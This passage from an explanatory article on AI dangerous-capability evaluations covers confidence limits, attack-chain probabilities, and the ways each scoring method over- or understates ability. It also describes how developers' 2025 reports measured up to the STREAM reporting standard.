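More runs could settle the first verdict. If the true average is 46%, about 37 runs of each task would bring the upper limit below 50%. This assumes the evaluator cares only about these five tasks. If the tasks are a sample of hacking skill in general, differences between them widen the range to roughly 6% to 86%, and the evaluator needs to add tasks rather than runs to narrow it.

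None of the three rules fits an attacker who must complete all five tasks in order. With one attempt at each and the observed success rates, the chance of completing the whole attack is

1 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.24%.

With ten attempts at each step and a dependable way to recognise success, the chance of completing the chain rises to about 41%. An evaluator who started from this threat would have tested the whole chain, or multiplied the steps' success rates after allowing for the right number of attempts at each, instead of using a count of tasks.

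Testing several tasks also affects the chance of a wrong verdict. If the rule raises an alarm when any one of five tasks exceeds its requirement, and each has a 5% chance of doing so by luck, the chance of a false alarm can reach 23%. Using 99% limits for each task brings it below 5%. An evaluator who will clear the model only if all five tasks are below their requirements doesn't need this correction, because if one task is truly above its requirement, the evaluator has at most a 5% chance of clearing that task, and therefore the model.

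### Which way each method errs

The confidence limit is only as reliable as the score it is based on. Most ways of scoring a test can make a model look either more or less capable than it is.

| Method | Overstates the relevant ability when | Understates it when |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected multiple-choice score | Guesses or cues earn credit | The answer key is wrong |
| Formula score | The model can eliminate options | Its wrong answers are firm mistakes, not guesses |
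| All-or-nothing credit | The model knows how many statements are true | A partly correct answer would still help the actor |
| Counting refusals as correct | The model couldn't have answered | – |
| Counting refusals as wrong | – | The model could have answered |
| IRT with a guessing parameter | Strong models have seen the items | A specialised skill looks like luck |
| pass@1 | Every step has to work | The actor can retry and check |
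| pass@k | The actor can't recognise a success | The actor has more than k tries |
| pass^k | The model has memorised the tested version | Failures cost the actor little |
| Majority vote | The actor can ask only once | The right answer is rare but easy to check |
| Removing successes that fail an audit | The audit misses leaks or grading errors | An unintended route is also dangerous |
| Upper confidence limit | There are few runs | Better elicitation would raise the score |
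| Lower confidence limit | The grader passes wrong answers | There are few runs |

An evaluator who wants to rule out a danger should choose methods that tend to overstate the ability, such as allowing a generous number of tries. Showing that the danger exists calls for methods that tend to understate it, so the evaluator should count only audited successes that the actor could reproduce.

Being generous everywhere can make a test useless, though. With ten tries per question, even a blind guesser would pass most four-option tests, so those tests couldn't show that a model is below the safety threshold. Evaluators should save generous assumptions for things they can't measure, such as how much an attacker could improve the setup. They can measure the score that guessing alone would produce, so they should account for it.

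### What developers are asked to report

Readers need both the percentage and the number of runs to calculate a confidence limit. A score of 30% on one task has limits of 9% and 61% if it comes from ten runs, and about 22% and 38% if it comes from a hundred.

STREAM, a reporting standard with 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, covers most of the information readers need. Under the standard, developers should report the number of evaluation runs and a measure of uncertainty. They should also state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance.

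*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three reports from spring 2025 with this standard. Only Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included labelled confidence intervals for the virology test, but it left out the human baseline, which OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 both included. None of the three gave concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. The reviewers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so other developers' reports at the time were probably worse.

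STREAM also asks developers to disclose any departure from a benchmark's usual method. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one right answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio gave the two models its all-or-nothing version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader who saw only the first result could have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

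In 2025, too, AI companies varied in how much they disclosed about repeated attempts. A July 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute lists only Anthropic and OpenAI as describing how they used them. Anthropic, for example, used pass@5 on long virology questions. Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned no such methods, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI reported no tests.

These reviews cover models that are now well over a year old, and some practices have changed. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra includes indicative thresholds for its biology tests. The first version of STREAM doesn't cover cyber tests, but AISI's reports on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower give the number of successes and attempts, so readers can calculate the limits and apply a different required rate.
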